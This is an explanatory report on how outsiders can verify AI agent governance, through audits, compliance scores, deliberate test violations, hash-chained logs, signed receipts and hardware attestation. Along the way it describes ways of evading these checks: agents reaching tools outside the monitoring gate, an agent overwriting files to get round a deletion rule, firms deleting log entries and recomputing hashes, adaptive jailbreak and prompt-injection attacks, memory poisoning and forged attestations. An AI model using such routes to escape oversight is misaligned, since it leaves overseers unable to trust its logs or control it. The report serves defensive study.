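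The current rules keep this division of labour. FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) illustrates it with a firewall. The company first verifies that blocking rules are in place, then validates that the firewall is blocking traffic, for example by counting what it stopped. The assessor examines both steps at a technical level, down to the code where appropriate. Validation tests operating effectiveness, but neither step shows that the company picked the right traffic to block.

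For class C, FedRAMP's *Security Decision Record* (2026) also requires companies to publish a history of daily figures for each indicator, going back up to a year where they exist. If the folder-tidying firm had to supply a similar record for its deletion rule, the hospital could see two bad months in the spring, or two months with no data, and ask about them.

FedRAMP warns assessors not to rely on the dashboard alone, because a "green status can hide missing accounts, incomplete inventory, faulty integrations". It tells them to trace important results from end to end, asking which machines are in scope, where the data come from, what code or human decision turns the data into a result, what counts as a failure, and what the company does when one occurs. FedRAMP also notes that a failing result may be a good sign about the monitor, since it may have found a real weakness, though a coverage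 score can't reflect this.

An assessor may suggest clearer tests, but should not design the company's solution and then certify it. The company may not edit the substance of the assessor's findings. FedRAMP makes the final certification decision, and each agency decides whether the service suits its own use.

A remaining weakness of the arrangement is that two assessors could follow the same rules and do very different amounts of work. In its recap of the second pilot, which drew 14 qualifying submissions, FedRAMP (2026) reports that assessors liked the collaborative approach but were unsure how deeply and widely they had to test. The recap also lists practices that made reviews much faster, including having the assessor read the code behind the company's automated checks.

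### How auditors test a company's own reports

US law makes a similar division explicit in financial reporting. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404(a) requires the management of a listed company to assess each year whether its controls over financial reporting work. Section 404(b) requires the company's outside auditor to attest to that assessment.

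In 2007 the Securities and Exchange Commission issued guidance that lets managers use the results of ongoing monitoring as evidence when they assess their company's controls, with more direct testing where the risk is higher. The auditor makes a separate assessment under the PCAOB's AS 2201, testing the controls and giving an opinion directly on them. Since 2010 the law has exempted many smaller companies from the auditor's assessment, but not from management's. Researchers have studied how often companies misreport their controls.

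An auditor will often want to use a report that the company's own system produced, such as the list of exceptions from the payment monitor. The PCAOB's standard on audit evidence allows this if the auditor tests whether the report is accurate and complete, or tests the controls that are supposed to keep it so. The report must also be detailed enough for the purpose. For the payment monitor, the work might go as follows:

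- To test accuracy, the auditor picks entries from the list and traces them back to the original payments.
- To test completeness, the auditor works in the other direction. Payments on the bank statement should all appear in the data feed. An auditor who starts from the feed can never discover a payment that the feed left out.
- To test the logic, the auditor reads the query, or creates a supplier and pays it under the same login in a test copy of the system, and sees whether an alert appears.
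- To test whether the logic stayed the same all year, the auditor checks who can change the program and reads the record of changes.

The last of these gives automation an advantage over manual work. A clerk who checked invoices carefully in January may be careless in July, but an unchanged program should treat the same data in the same way. AS 2201 therefore allows "benchmarking". Once an auditor has tested an automated control, the auditor may rely on that test in later years without repeating it in full, as long as the program is unchanged and the controls over program changes, access and computer operations still work. Trust in an automated monitor can in this way outlast a single audit, but it depends on a test by someone who could have reported that the monitor failed.

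### Whether monitoring reduces errors or breaches

The best evidence from finance is encouraging but indirect. In *Examining the Potential Benefits of Internal Control Monitoring Technology*, Masli, Peters and colleagues (2010) studied companies that announced they were adopting software to monitor their internal controls in the years after Sarbanes-Oxley. These companies were less likely than others to disclose a material weakness, which is a serious gap in financial controls, and their audit fees and audit delays grew less. But they may have been better run to begin with, so the study doesn't show that the software caused these results.

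Fraud surveys have a similar problem because they include only detected frauds. In the cases that the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners collected for its 2024 report, organisations that proactively monitored their data lost about half as much to a typical fraud as organisations that did not. Monitoring could produce this pattern by catching thefts early, or by catching small thefts and missing large ones.

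The closest precedent for a graded security dashboard is the US State Department's iPost system. From 2008, iPost scanned computers at embassies and offices, added up risk points for missing patches and weak settings, and gave each site a letter grade. Site managers could see what to fix and evidently fixed much of it, since the department reported that its risk score fell by about 90% in a year.

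In 2011 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that iPost covered Windows computers but not the other equipment on the same network, and that the department couldn't show how far the scores reflected the threats it faced. The 90% fall was probably a real improvement in what iPost measured, but the scores didn't measure break-ins, and an outside body had to point out what the grades left out.

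There is hardly any evidence yet about the outcomes of FedRAMP 20x. Teuscher gives a participant's account of lower cost and fresher evidence, but no data on breaches. The first full certifications are only a few months old. Will quotes the programme as saying that agencies already use the pilot services widely, but that it lacks the data to demonstrate this properly. Even good incident records would be hard to interpret, because better monitoring finds more problems, so a company may well report more failures after adopting it.

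So there is good reason to believe that automated monitoring finds faults sooner and prompts people to fix them. The evidence that it prevents serious losses is much weaker. Almost none of the evidence is about whether a good result from a company's own monitor predicts that the company is safe, which is what an outsider like the hospital would ask.

### What agent tooling has and what it lacks

Software that governs agents already has some of the features that make payment monitoring work. It can apply fixed rules to every action, faster than any reviewer, and record each decision. *AAGATE* (Huang, Lambros and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform that sends all of an agent's calls to outside tools, files and databases through one gate, scores security signals continuously, and can cut off an agent within milliseconds. This platform is much closer to the payment monitor than the import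 check in Microsoft's toolkit is.

| What makes a monitor trustworthy | Payment monitoring | Agent tooling |
|---|---|---|
| The same data give the same result | Yes | Yes for fixed rules, but not reliably when a language model is the judge |
| Every event reaches the monitor | The auditor compares the feed with bank statements | Only while the agent can't act outside the gate |
| The test looks at what the control did | Yes, at actual payments | Yes for a log of blocked actions, no for an import check |
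| Someone follows up the exceptions | The owner of the queue | The firm decides |
| An outsider tests the monitor | The auditor, at larger listed companies | Only if a customer or regulator insists |

Complete monitoring is harder to achieve for agents than for payments. Kaptein and colleagues distinguish voluntary compliance, in which the agent calls the checking software and could skip the call, from enforced compliance, in which no action can proceed without passing through it. They think only enforced compliance gives verifiable guarantees. Even then, an agent that can write and run code might bypass the check by reaching a tool directly, and the monitor would report no violation because it had no record of the action. They list this kind of bypass as an open problem.

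An independent tester is often missing as well. AAGATE includes an internal red team, a component that plays the attacker and re-examines the agent's actions before they go ahead. This second check is useful, but it is part of the same platform and run by the same firm. A fault in the shared data feed could cause errors in both the agent's monitor and the red team component. Huang and colleagues describe the platform's design but give no test results.

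Benchmarking would also need care. An auditor could test a fixed rule against deletion once and rely on the result until someone changed the rule. But the agent's supplier may replace its language model, and the new model may get around the rule in a way the old one never tried, such as overwriting a file. The old test would then be a poor guide, even though the program had not changed.

Perplexity's class C certification concerns the security of the cloud service surrounding the agent, including its accounts, networks, logs and backups. An agency that relies on it learns something about how well the company protects federal data, but much less about whether an agent with legitimate access to a folder will delete the wrong file.

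An outsider could partly solve the completeness problem for the folder-tidying agent by using a record that the firm doesn't control, as payment auditors do with bank statements. The hospital's own file server can log every deletion and overwrite, regardless of what the agent's governance software reports. If the hospital compared that log with the firm's monitoring report for the same month, any deletion missing from the report would show that the monitoring was incomplete.

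## The checkbox objection: a control can be installed and not work

Critics object that a category earns its tick in a coverage score once someone has mapped a control to it and a program has found that control. Neither step tests design effectiveness or operating effectiveness, so the folder-tidying firm's deletion rule would earn its tick even if it were switched off.

If sound and unsound agents get the tick equally often, the tick has an evidential weight of 1, which means it is no evidence that an agent is sound. But firms that install controls may tend to run them well, and then even a crude tick would give the hospital some evidence. The strength of the objection therefore depends on how a particular tool awards its ticks and on whether organisations with good scores suffer less harm.

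### Three versions of one list

Microsoft has published several accounts of how its Agent Governance Toolkit covers OWASP's ten agentic risks. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) numbers these risks ASI01 to ASI10. Microsoft's *OWASP Agentic Top 10*, a compliance mapping last updated in March 2026, marks all ten as covered. In a separate reference architecture, Microsoft rates eight of eleven risks as fully covered and three as partly covered. The eleventh, agent untraceability, isn't on OWASP's list.

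The verifier that produces the letter grade uses yet another list, the ten checks in Microsoft's *Compliance Verification & Attestation*. These checks use OWASP's numbering but mostly cover different subjects.

| OWASP's risk | Compliance mapping | Reference architecture | Verifier's check with the same number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 01 Agent goal hijack | Covered | Full | Prompt injection |
| 02 Tool misuse | Covered | Full | Insecure tool use |
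| 03 Identity and privilege abuse | Covered | Full | Excessive agency |
| 04 Supply chain vulnerabilities | Covered | Partial | Unauthorised escalation |
| 05 Unexpected code execution | Covered | Full | Trust boundary violation |
| 06 Memory and context poisoning | Covered | Partial | Insufficient logging |
| 07 Insecure communication between agents | Covered | Full | Insecure identity |
| 08 Cascading failures | Covered | Full | Policy bypass |
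| 09 Human-agent trust exploitation | Covered | Partial | Supply chain integrity |
| 10 Rogue agents | Covered | Full | Behavioural anomaly |

The reference architecture would score 70% on OWASP's ten risks if only full ratings count, and 100% if partial ratings count too. A score of 70% would be a C on the toolkit's scale.

Some of the verifier's checks, such as the one for the supply chain, match an OWASP risk with a different number. But four OWASP risks have no obvious counterpart among the ten checks: unexpected code execution, memory poisoning, cascading failures and human-agent trust. Microsoft states in its tutorial that ten out of ten means every OWASP risk has a component installed. It also assigns code execution to the Agent Runtime package and cascading failures to the Agent SRE package. None of the ten checks covers either package, so a firm could leave both out and still get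 an A.

The shared numbers could also mislead a careful reader. In OWASP's list, ASI-06 is memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants false text in the information that an agent stores for later tasks, and the agent may act on it weeks later. The verifier ticks ASI-06 when it finds a component for logging. If the hospital sees that tick and looks up the number in OWASP's list, it will conclude that the firm has a defence against memory poisoning.

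Microsoft's two mappings also conflict on the facts behind the three partial ratings:

- For the supply chain, the compliance mapping cites an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models, data and software that went into an agent. In the reference architecture, Microsoft writes that the toolkit generates no software bill of materials. Both statements can be true, because the component cited in the compliance mapping is a specification, a document that describes what such a list should contain.
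- For memory poisoning, the compliance mapping cites access rules for the agent's memory and a system that checks claims against several models. The reference architecture lists the lack of a memory sandbox, or of any module dedicated to checking the agent's context, as a known gap.
- For human trust, where the danger is that people approve harmful actions because an agent sounds convincing, the compliance mapping cites approval workflows. According to the reference architecture, the toolkit has none built in.

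The pages may describe different versions or installations, because the reference architecture draws much of its evidence from an extension for GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant. But a buyer who sees "10/10" can't tell which description fits the agent being offered.

One mapping can also serve as evidence for another. Microsoft's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2026) rates the toolkit as fully addressing 12 of 19 parts of NIST's framework and partly addressing the other seven. "OWASP 10/10" is part of the evidence for one full rating. Another full rating is based on Microsoft having written mapping documents for seven frameworks, so writing mappings improves the score.

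Microsoft's page calls the 19 parts subcategories, but they are NIST's categories, which contain 72 subcategories in total. Some of the descriptions also differ from NIST's. For example, Microsoft describes GOVERN 4 as practices with third parties, which NIST puts under GOVERN 6. NIST's GOVERN 4 is about a culture that considers and communicates AI risk. Microsoft does repeat on this page that the mapping is not a certification, and it acknowledges that the toolkit doesn't yet evaluate whether its own measurements are effective.

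### Installed, but enforcing nothing

Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* acknowledges that if a developer adds the toolkit to an agent but forgets to load any policy files, the toolkit allows every action, and the governance dashboard can still show "governed". The verifier's basic mode would still give this agent an A.

Microsoft recommends a strict mode, which denies anything the policies don't explicitly allow, and offers a command that detects permissive defaults. It is also working on dashboard indicators that reflect actual enforcement. If the toolkit hits an error while evaluating a policy, it denies the action, which is the safe choice.

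A component can also load correctly and still approve everything. In the reference architecture, Microsoft traces two incidents to functions that should have checked whether to trust another agent but always returned "true". The toolkit now has a code reviewer that flags these placeholders as critical. This is a better test than an import check because it examines what the function does.

The logs are limited as evidence of operating effectiveness because they record what the agent attempted and whether the toolkit allowed it, but not whether the action had the intended effect. If the folder-tidying agent is allowed to move files to an archive, and the archive accepts a patient's file but fails to store it, the log would show a permitted move and no violation. Microsoft's *Securing MCP*, an April 2026 post about a protocol that connects agents to tools, lists "execution outcome" as something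 the logs record. That is consistent with the limitations page only if "outcome" means that the call ran.

The toolkit also judges each action separately, so it would let an agent read a customer list and then post it in a public channel if the policies permitted both steps. Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, describes harmful sequences of legitimate tools that stay "in policy" as one way tool misuse happens. Microsoft marks tool misuse as covered in both mappings, although checks on sequences are still on its roadmap.

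The full rating for identity and privilege abuse has a similar problem. In Sotiropoulos's example, a less privileged agent gets a powerful access token from a coding assistant, and an attacker uses that agent to make a private code repository public. The reference architecture bases its full rating on removing personal data and on role-based permissions, neither of which would obviously prevent misuse of a leaked token. According to the limitations page, the toolkit doesn't track which credentials an agent holds or revoke them when a task ends. The compliance mapping cites controls that are more relevant, including cryptographic identities and a rule that an agent can delegate only permissions it already has.

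Checking agents one at a time can miss violations that they commit together. Forrester's *Does Your ‘Agent Governance’ End Up Governing Everything But The Agent Itself?* gives the example of a company that limits itself to one message per customer per day. Five agents, each handling a different product line, contact the same customer on the same day. Each agent obeys its own limit, so five compliance reports would show no violations, but the customer gets five messages.

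### An older complaint about audits

Michael Power, a British professor of accounting, made a broader version of the checkbox objection in *The Audit Society* (1997). Auditing had spread through British public life, including hospitals, schools and universities. Power argued that auditors often can't judge the work itself, so they examine the organisation's systems for controlling it. Organisations respond by building systems that are easy to audit, and the audit becomes a ritual that reassures people whether or not the work has improved.

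Power described two ways this goes wrong. In "decoupling", the audit has its own staff and paperwork but doesn't change the work. In "colonisation", the audit changes the work by pushing people towards whatever auditors can check. For the folder-tidying firm, decoupling would mean running the verifier and filing the result. Colonisation would mean spending a month on the ten listed components when the agent's real problem is that it can overwrite files.

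The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once the authorities use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its popular form, that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

Suppose 90% of careful firms and 30% of careless ones have installed a governance toolkit because they wanted it. Its presence then has an evidential weight of 3, since careful firms are three times as likely to have it. If hospitals start to demand a Grade A and every firm installs the toolkit, the weight falls to 1, even though nobody has lied and the software hasn't changed.

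US federal agencies had this problem for years under the Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002 (FISMA). The law required yearly security reports, which a congressional committee turned into letter grades. The State Department spent $133 million over six years on about 95,000 pages of security documents for some 150 systems. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office criticised the required measures because they mostly recorded whether agencies had carried out an activity, not how well. For instance, agencies reported the share of employees who had taken security training without measuring what they had learned.

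Missing paperwork can still be a useful warning, even when complete paperwork offers little reassurance. In November 2014 the inspector general of the Office of Personnel Management, which keeps federal employees' records, reported that 11 of the agency's 47 major systems lacked a valid security authorisation. The next year, the agency disclosed that intruders had taken background-check records on 21.5 million people.

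### Whether compliant organisations have fewer breaches

Some evidence goes against the critics. Cyber Essentials is a British government scheme built on five basic technical controls, such as firewalls and prompt software updates. The government reports that organisations with these controls make 92% fewer cyber insurance claims.

In a 2023 study, Marsh McLennan, an insurance broker, compared organisations' answers to security questionnaires with their cyber incidents. Organisations that automatically applied secure settings to their computers were between five and six times less likely to have an incident. Those that used multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) for all remote access, administrator accounts and sensitive data were only 1.4 times less likely to have one. The ticked boxes evidently carried some information. But the multi-factor result also supports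 the critics, because an organisation could answer "yes" despite large gaps in its use of the measure.

Neither figure shows that the controls caused the difference, because organisations that harden their computers probably do many other things well. This matters less to an outsider deciding whom to trust, since a score that only identifies careful firms is still useful. The score would be less useful if every firm had to produce it.

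In *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?*, Angst, Block and colleagues (2017) distinguished American hospitals that adopted security technology symbolically from those that made it part of their work. They found that more security technology did not by itself reduce breaches, and that its effect depended on the kind of hospital using it.

Kwon and Johnson (2018), in *Meaningful Healthcare Security*, compared hospitals that attested to meeting federal standards for electronic health records with similar hospitals that had not. The attesting hospitals had fewer breaches by outsiders at first, but no further improvement the following year. Their accidental breaches by staff rose in the short term and fell later, though the early rise may partly reflect better detection. Attestation had no detectable link with malicious breaches by insiders. It therefore predicted different outcomes for different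 kinds of breach, which a single grade can't show.

Payment card statistics can overstate how well compliance prevents breaches. Verizon, which investigates breaches for clients, reported in 2015 that in ten years it had not found a breached company that was fully compliant with the card industry's security standard at the time of the breach. But the same report found that only 28.6% of companies were still fully compliant less than a year after passing an assessment, so most companies that never had a breach would have failed too. Investigators also look harder for lapses after a theft.

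The American retailer Target passed its assessment in September 2013, and within three months thieves had taken about 40 million card numbers. Target's detection software raised alarms during the attack, but staff did not act on them in time.

These results suggest that specific technical controls are associated with fewer incidents when applied everywhere, and that general statements of compliance are less predictive of incidents. None of the studies covered AI agents.

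### Breaking the rule on purpose

A defender of scores can accept this objection and reply that a score could count controls that have passed a test. Prediction Guard's *Red Teaming Agentic AI* reports the results of a vendor's attacks on agents protected by its own product. The product blocked only 33% of attacks in each of two OWASP categories, memory poisoning and cascading failures. A coverage score would mark those categories as covered, just as it would a category where the product blocked every attack.

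Microsoft's own test used 60 requests, 45 adversarial and 15 legitimate. According to *Benchmark*, the test's documentation, 12 of the 45 adversarial requests (26.67%) succeeded with safety instructions in the prompt alone, and none succeeded with enforcement. Neither approach blocked a legitimate request.

The 26.67% comes from a simulation. The prompt-only side "simulates an LLM", and its average response time of 0.02 milliseconds is far too short for a real one. The attackers asked for things like deleting tables, sometimes with a trick to override the instructions or a false claim to be an executive. The enforced side could only run read-only database queries and read files in one folder, so it couldn't carry out such requests, however persuasive they were.

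That is a strength of enforcement, and the test confirms that these rules worked. But the test used fixed requests and didn't cover poisoned memory, cascading failures or leaks made up of permitted steps. The folder-tidying agent also needs to move files, so it couldn't run under the same read-only rules.

A deliberate test violation for that agent's deletion rule might go as follows:

1. The tester puts a worthless file in one of the agent's folders.
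2. In a test copy with the rule switched off, the tester confirms that the delete command removes the file. Otherwise the file might survive the real test for some unrelated reason, such as a permission setting.
3. With the rule on, the tester sends the delete command straight to the governance software. If the tester only asks the agent, its language model may refuse, and the refusal would hide a broken rule.
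4. The tester checks the file server to see whether the file is still there, because the governance log records only the attempt.
5. The tester orders a permitted action too, since software that blocked everything would also pass.
6. The tester repeats the test on unannounced dates, so that a rule switched off between March and May has a good chance of failing.

Such tests can give very different results from a checklist. In 2015, news organisations reported that undercover testers from the US Department of Homeland Security had carried banned items through airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. The checkpoints had scanners and trained staff, so a list of installed controls would have looked complete.

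### How much a clean run of tests proves

Suppose a tester runs n trials and the control never fails. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of a clean run is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives the rule of three:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 300 trials without a failure, the tester can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%, because at a higher rate fewer than one in twenty sets of 300 trials would be free of failures. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, which is practical for software but not for a person testing by hand.

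A control that never fails is about 20 times as likely to produce 300 clean trials as one that fails 1% of the time, but only about 1.35 times as likely as one that fails 0.1% of the time. 300 clean trials are therefore strong evidence against frequent failure but almost no evidence against rare failure.

The rule requires independent trials, drawn at random from the situations the agent meets in use. Three hundred rewordings of one request are closer to a single trial. A control that follows a fixed rule will give the same answer each time it receives the same command, even if it is tested 300 times. The tester also has to count every failure. One failure in 300 trials raises the upper limit to about 1.6%, and a firm that repairs the fault has to start a new count.

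The rule isn't valid for Microsoft's 45 blocked attacks, because people wrote them for the test instead of sampling them from real use. Applying it anyway would give a limit of about 7%.

### When an attacker chooses the inputs

Random trials measure how often a control fails on average, whereas an attacker looks for the cases in which it fails. Suppose a filter misses one phrasing in 100,000. A run of 300 random trials would find no failures 99.7% of the time, but an attacker who found that phrasing could get through every time. Attackers can also keep trying. If a control fails 1% of the time, 300 independent attempts give an attacker a 95% chance of at least one success.

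*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* shows how much the choice of input can matter. It uses published results for an early version of GPT-4 that was given email addresses and then asked to reveal them. The model disclosed the addresses in 0% of trials when the prompt contained no example of a disclosure, 51% when it contained one, and 84% when it contained three. Testing only prompts without examples would have missed the problem, however many trials were run. Eticas, an AI auditing company, bases its grade on the worst result and gives the model an E.

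Newer defences have had the same trouble. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, adapting their methods to each one. In the originally published results, almost no attacks succeeded against most of these defences. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

A useful test of whether a control withstands attackers therefore needs people or programs that know how the control works and change tactics when an attack fails. Their report should state how long they tried, what access they had and which methods they used, because no simple formula converts unsuccessful attacks into a failure rate for the control.

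The firm can also limit the attacker's choices by denying the agent's account permission to delete or overwrite patient records, so that the wording of a malicious request no longer matters. The tester can then list every command that could destroy a record and try each one. This is far more manageable than sampling an endless variety of prompts, as long as the list is complete.

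## The case for technical proof: logs, signatures and hardware attestation

If the firm won't let the hospital test the agent, the hospital has to trust the firm's account of what its tests found and which software was running. Supporters of technical proof want to replace that trust with evidence outsiders can check mathematically, so that a falsified record would fail the check.

### Hashes and the toolkit's integrity check

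Most of these techniques start from a hash, the fingerprint that no longer matches once someone has edited the file. The toolkit's integrity check applies this to the governance software itself. Microsoft gives the example of someone rewriting the function that evaluates policies so that it always answers "allow". An import check would still find the function. The integrity check works in three steps:

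1. The operator runs a command that hashes the source files of 15 modules and the compiled code of four critical functions. These functions evaluate policies, resolve conflicts between them, add entries to the audit log, and decide whether another agent is verified.
2. The command saves the hashes in a file, which serves as the baseline.
3. Later, the operator runs the check again. If a hash differs from the baseline, the check fails and names the altered module.

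This check would catch a careless edit or an intruder's change. But if the firm rewrites the policy function before generating the baseline, every later check will pass. In the longer of Microsoft's samples, the script finds no baseline, so it creates one, records the integrity check as passed and approves the agent.

The hospital could rely more on the check if Microsoft published the correct hashes for each release. The hospital would still have to trust that the firm's hashes came from the machine that runs the agent.

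The check also covers only the toolkit's code. An engineer who unloads the policy file that contains the deletion rule changes none of the 15 modules, so the check would have passed throughout the two months when the rule was off.

### A hash is not a signature

Microsoft describes the record that contains the letter grade as "signed", but the sample record has only a SHA-256 hash, with no signature or key. Anyone can compute a hash, so a firm with a C could change the grade to an A and replace the hash with a new one that matches. The hash would expose the edit only if the hospital had already received the original hash some other way.

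A digital signature relies on two matching keys, a private key that the signer keeps secret and a public key. A program uses the private key to compute a signature from the record, and anyone with the public key can check it. Someone who edits the record can't make a new valid signature without the private key. If the hospital knows that the public key is the firm's, a valid signature shows that someone with the firm's private key signed exactly this record.

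Another part of the toolkit does use signatures. Microsoft's *Offline-Verifiable Decision Receipts* describes software that issues a signed receipt each time an agent tries to use a tool. In the example, the policy lets the agent read data but not delete files, and the software signs receipts for two permitted reads and one blocked deletion. An outsider can check the receipts without contacting the firm. *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) proposes a common format for such receipts, so that one program could check those from many suppliers.

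The firm can sign a false receipt as easily as a true one, and so can anyone who steals its key. Microsoft's *Add TEE keystore with SEV-SNP attestation for agent identity* (2026) warns that an intruder who copies an agent's key from an ordinary disk can sign as that agent from another machine, and it proposes protecting the key with secure hardware.

### A log of 1,000 actions with 50 missing

A hash chain makes it harder to change old records. The software computes each entry's hash from the entry's contents and the previous entry's hash:

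hash of entry n = SHA-256(contents of entry n, hash of entry n − 1)

If someone changes entry 400, its hash changes and no longer matches the one stored in entry 401. Microsoft's *Merkle Chain for Audit Tamper Evidence* explains that the toolkit's chain reveals edits, deletions and reordering, but does not protect against someone replacing the whole chain.

Suppose the folder-tidying agent's log has 1,000 entries, and entries 401 to 450 show it overwriting patient records. The firm deletes those 50. Entry 451 still contains the hash of the missing entry 450, so the check fails. But the firm can link entry 451 to entry 400 and recompute the last 550 hashes. Microsoft's draft audit specification requires each hash to take less than 100 microseconds, so this would take less than a tenth of a second. The resulting chain of 950 entries would pass the check.

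The new chain's last hash would be different, though. If the hospital received the original chain's last hash when the log had 1,000 entries, it can see that the new chain doesn't contain that hash.

| What happened to the 50 entries | Checking the chain alone | Comparing it with a hash held by the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted from the middle, with no other change | Detected | Detected |
| Deleted from the middle, with later hashes recomputed | Not detected | Detected |
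| Deleted from the end | Not detected | Detected |
| Never written | Not detected | Not detected |

The hospital has to receive the hash before the firm deletes anything. If the firm sends a hash every midnight, it can still rewrite that day's entries before the next hash is due.

If the software never wrote the 50 entries, the hospital receives a correct hash of an incomplete log. The chain can prove that nobody has changed the recorded entries, but not that every action has an entry. Entries can be missing because someone switched off logging for an hour or the agent used a tool without going through the governance software.

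One of Microsoft's two replies to the problem of unlogged actions is that sequential entry numbers would reveal a gap. The same draft, though, defines the entry identifiers as random strings. It does include a running counter for file changes within a session, but no counter can reveal an action that never reached the counting software.

The other reply is that the software can't authorise an action without logging it. That would guarantee a complete record of authorised actions only if the software safely stored each entry before letting the action proceed. The draft instead requires that logging not delay decisions, and it lets a full export queue discard events. A firm could make a high-risk agent wait for each entry to be stored, but the agent would then stop whenever the log storage failed.

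The toolkit's chain also leaves part of each entry unprotected. The hash covers nine fields but not the policy version, an omission Microsoft acknowledges and plans to fix. It also doesn't cover the policy decision or the rule that matched. Someone could therefore change a recorded "allow" to "deny" without breaking the chain, although a protected field, such as the outcome, might contradict the edit.

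By default, the software deletes the contents of entries after 90 days but keeps their hashes. If the hospital asked in September about a rule that was off from March to May, the firm could show that the chain for those months was intact, but it could not show what the agent did unless it had archived the entries.

### One history for every reader

A firm could send one hash to the hospital and another to its insurer, each matching a different version of the log. A public transparency log is meant to prevent this by giving everyone the same list to read, one that its operator may only add to. The firm posts its latest hash there and keeps its own log entries private. The operator regularly publishes a single hash that summarises the whole list, and readers compare these summaries. If two summaries for the same moment differ, the operator has shown people different histories. Browsers such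 as Chrome already rely on such logs to expose falsely issued website certificates.

The summary usually comes from a Merkle tree. A program hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash is left. To show that an entry is in the list, someone supplies the neighbouring hash at each level, which takes about 10 hashes for 1,000 entries and 20 for a million. The hospital can therefore check one entry without seeing the others.

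Microsoft's draft includes such a tree and allows firms to post summaries of an agent's sessions to an outside service. In the current preview, however, the function meant to send the summaries only labels them "local", so a firm has to arrange the outside copy itself.

### Proving which code was loaded

Remote attestation uses a signing key that the assessed firm doesn't control. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates so that even the machine's administrator shouldn't be able to read or change what runs there. The platform can use the key to sign a statement identifying the program it loaded into the enclave.

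Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, apply this to developers who advertise a guardrail, meaning software that screens an agent's actions or replies, but may not actually run it. Their method has four steps:

1. The developer loads an open-source program containing the guardrail into an enclave, and the platform records the program's hash, called a measurement.
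2. The program loads the developer's agent, which can stay secret, and passes everything the agent receives and produces through the guardrail.
3. For each reply, the program hashes the user's request and the reply together. The platform signs a document containing this hash and the measurement.
4. The user works out the expected measurement from the published code, recomputes the hash of the request and reply, and checks the signature with the platform's public key.

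The researchers built this for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's cloud. They then changed a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a byte of the signed document in 100 trials, and the reply in another 100. The checks caught every change. The enclave made the guardrails and replies 25% to 38% slower, and each attestation took about a tenth of a second. The machine cost about 19 cents an hour, compared with 1 cent for an ordinary one that could run the agent.

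The attestation covered the code but not the models it called. The agent used GPT-5.1, and one of the two guardrails used a safety model called Llama Guard 3. Both ran on outside services, so the user would have to trust those services to run the right models.

Llama Guard 3 was also a fairly weak filter on the researchers' test data. It passed 89% of the safe texts and 46% of the unsafe ones, so even with perfect proof that the guardrail ran, a safe text was only about 1.9 times as likely to pass as an unsafe one (0.89 ÷ 0.46). Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise the system as proof of safety. They add that a dishonest developer can study the open-source guardrail and find ways around it.

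### Audits inside secure hardware

An AI company may refuse to give an auditor its model, and the auditor may refuse to give the company the test questions in case it trains the model on them. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes running the audit in an enclave that keeps both the model and the questions secret.

The company and the auditor each check the enclave's attestation, then send the enclave the encrypted model and test. The enclave runs the test and releases only the overall result, with an attestation that links the result to the hashes of the model and the test. A transparency log makes this attestation public. When a customer later uses the model, another enclave compares the model's hash with the audited one and stops if they differ. Each reply comes with an attestation that ties it to the audited model.

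The researchers built a prototype with Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, which they compressed to fit into the enclave's memory. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, summarisation and toxic content.

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Accuracy on general knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
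| No enclave, 4 cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, 8 cores | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| Graphics processor (GPU), uncompressed model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

By Schnabl and colleagues' measurements, the enclave run cost about 48 times as much as the GPU run. The enclave itself roughly doubled the cost, and most of the rest came from using an ordinary processor, because the Amazon enclaves in the prototype couldn't use a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues describe the audit as costing 21.7 times as much as GPU inference, but that figure compares the GPU with an unprotected processor. In the enclave, a reply of 400 tokens (roughly 300 words) would have taken more than three and a half minutes.

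Newer hardware has removed much of this overhead. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's protected GPUs add less than 7% overhead for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and almost none for one with 70 billion. But *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found a noticeable delay for models with 7 and 30 billion parameters, and recommends measuring each model separately.

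In 2025, Schnabl and colleagues noted that protected computing didn't yet work across several GPUs, which the largest models need. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system that encrypts the links between GPUs and combines Intel's attestation of the main processor with NVIDIA's attestation of the GPUs. *EnclaveX* (2026) found that attesting a processor and one GPU together took only about 1.2 seconds.

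The reader still has to trust the processor's manufacturer, the firmware that isolates the enclave, and the service that verifies attestations, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026). The *Crypto x AI* survey adds that hardware makers have traded some resistance to physical attacks for speed. That is a serious weakness when the assessed firm owns the machine. In October 2025, researchers used an attack called TEE.fail to show that someone with physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment could extract attestation keys from a fully updated Intel machine and use them to forge attestations.

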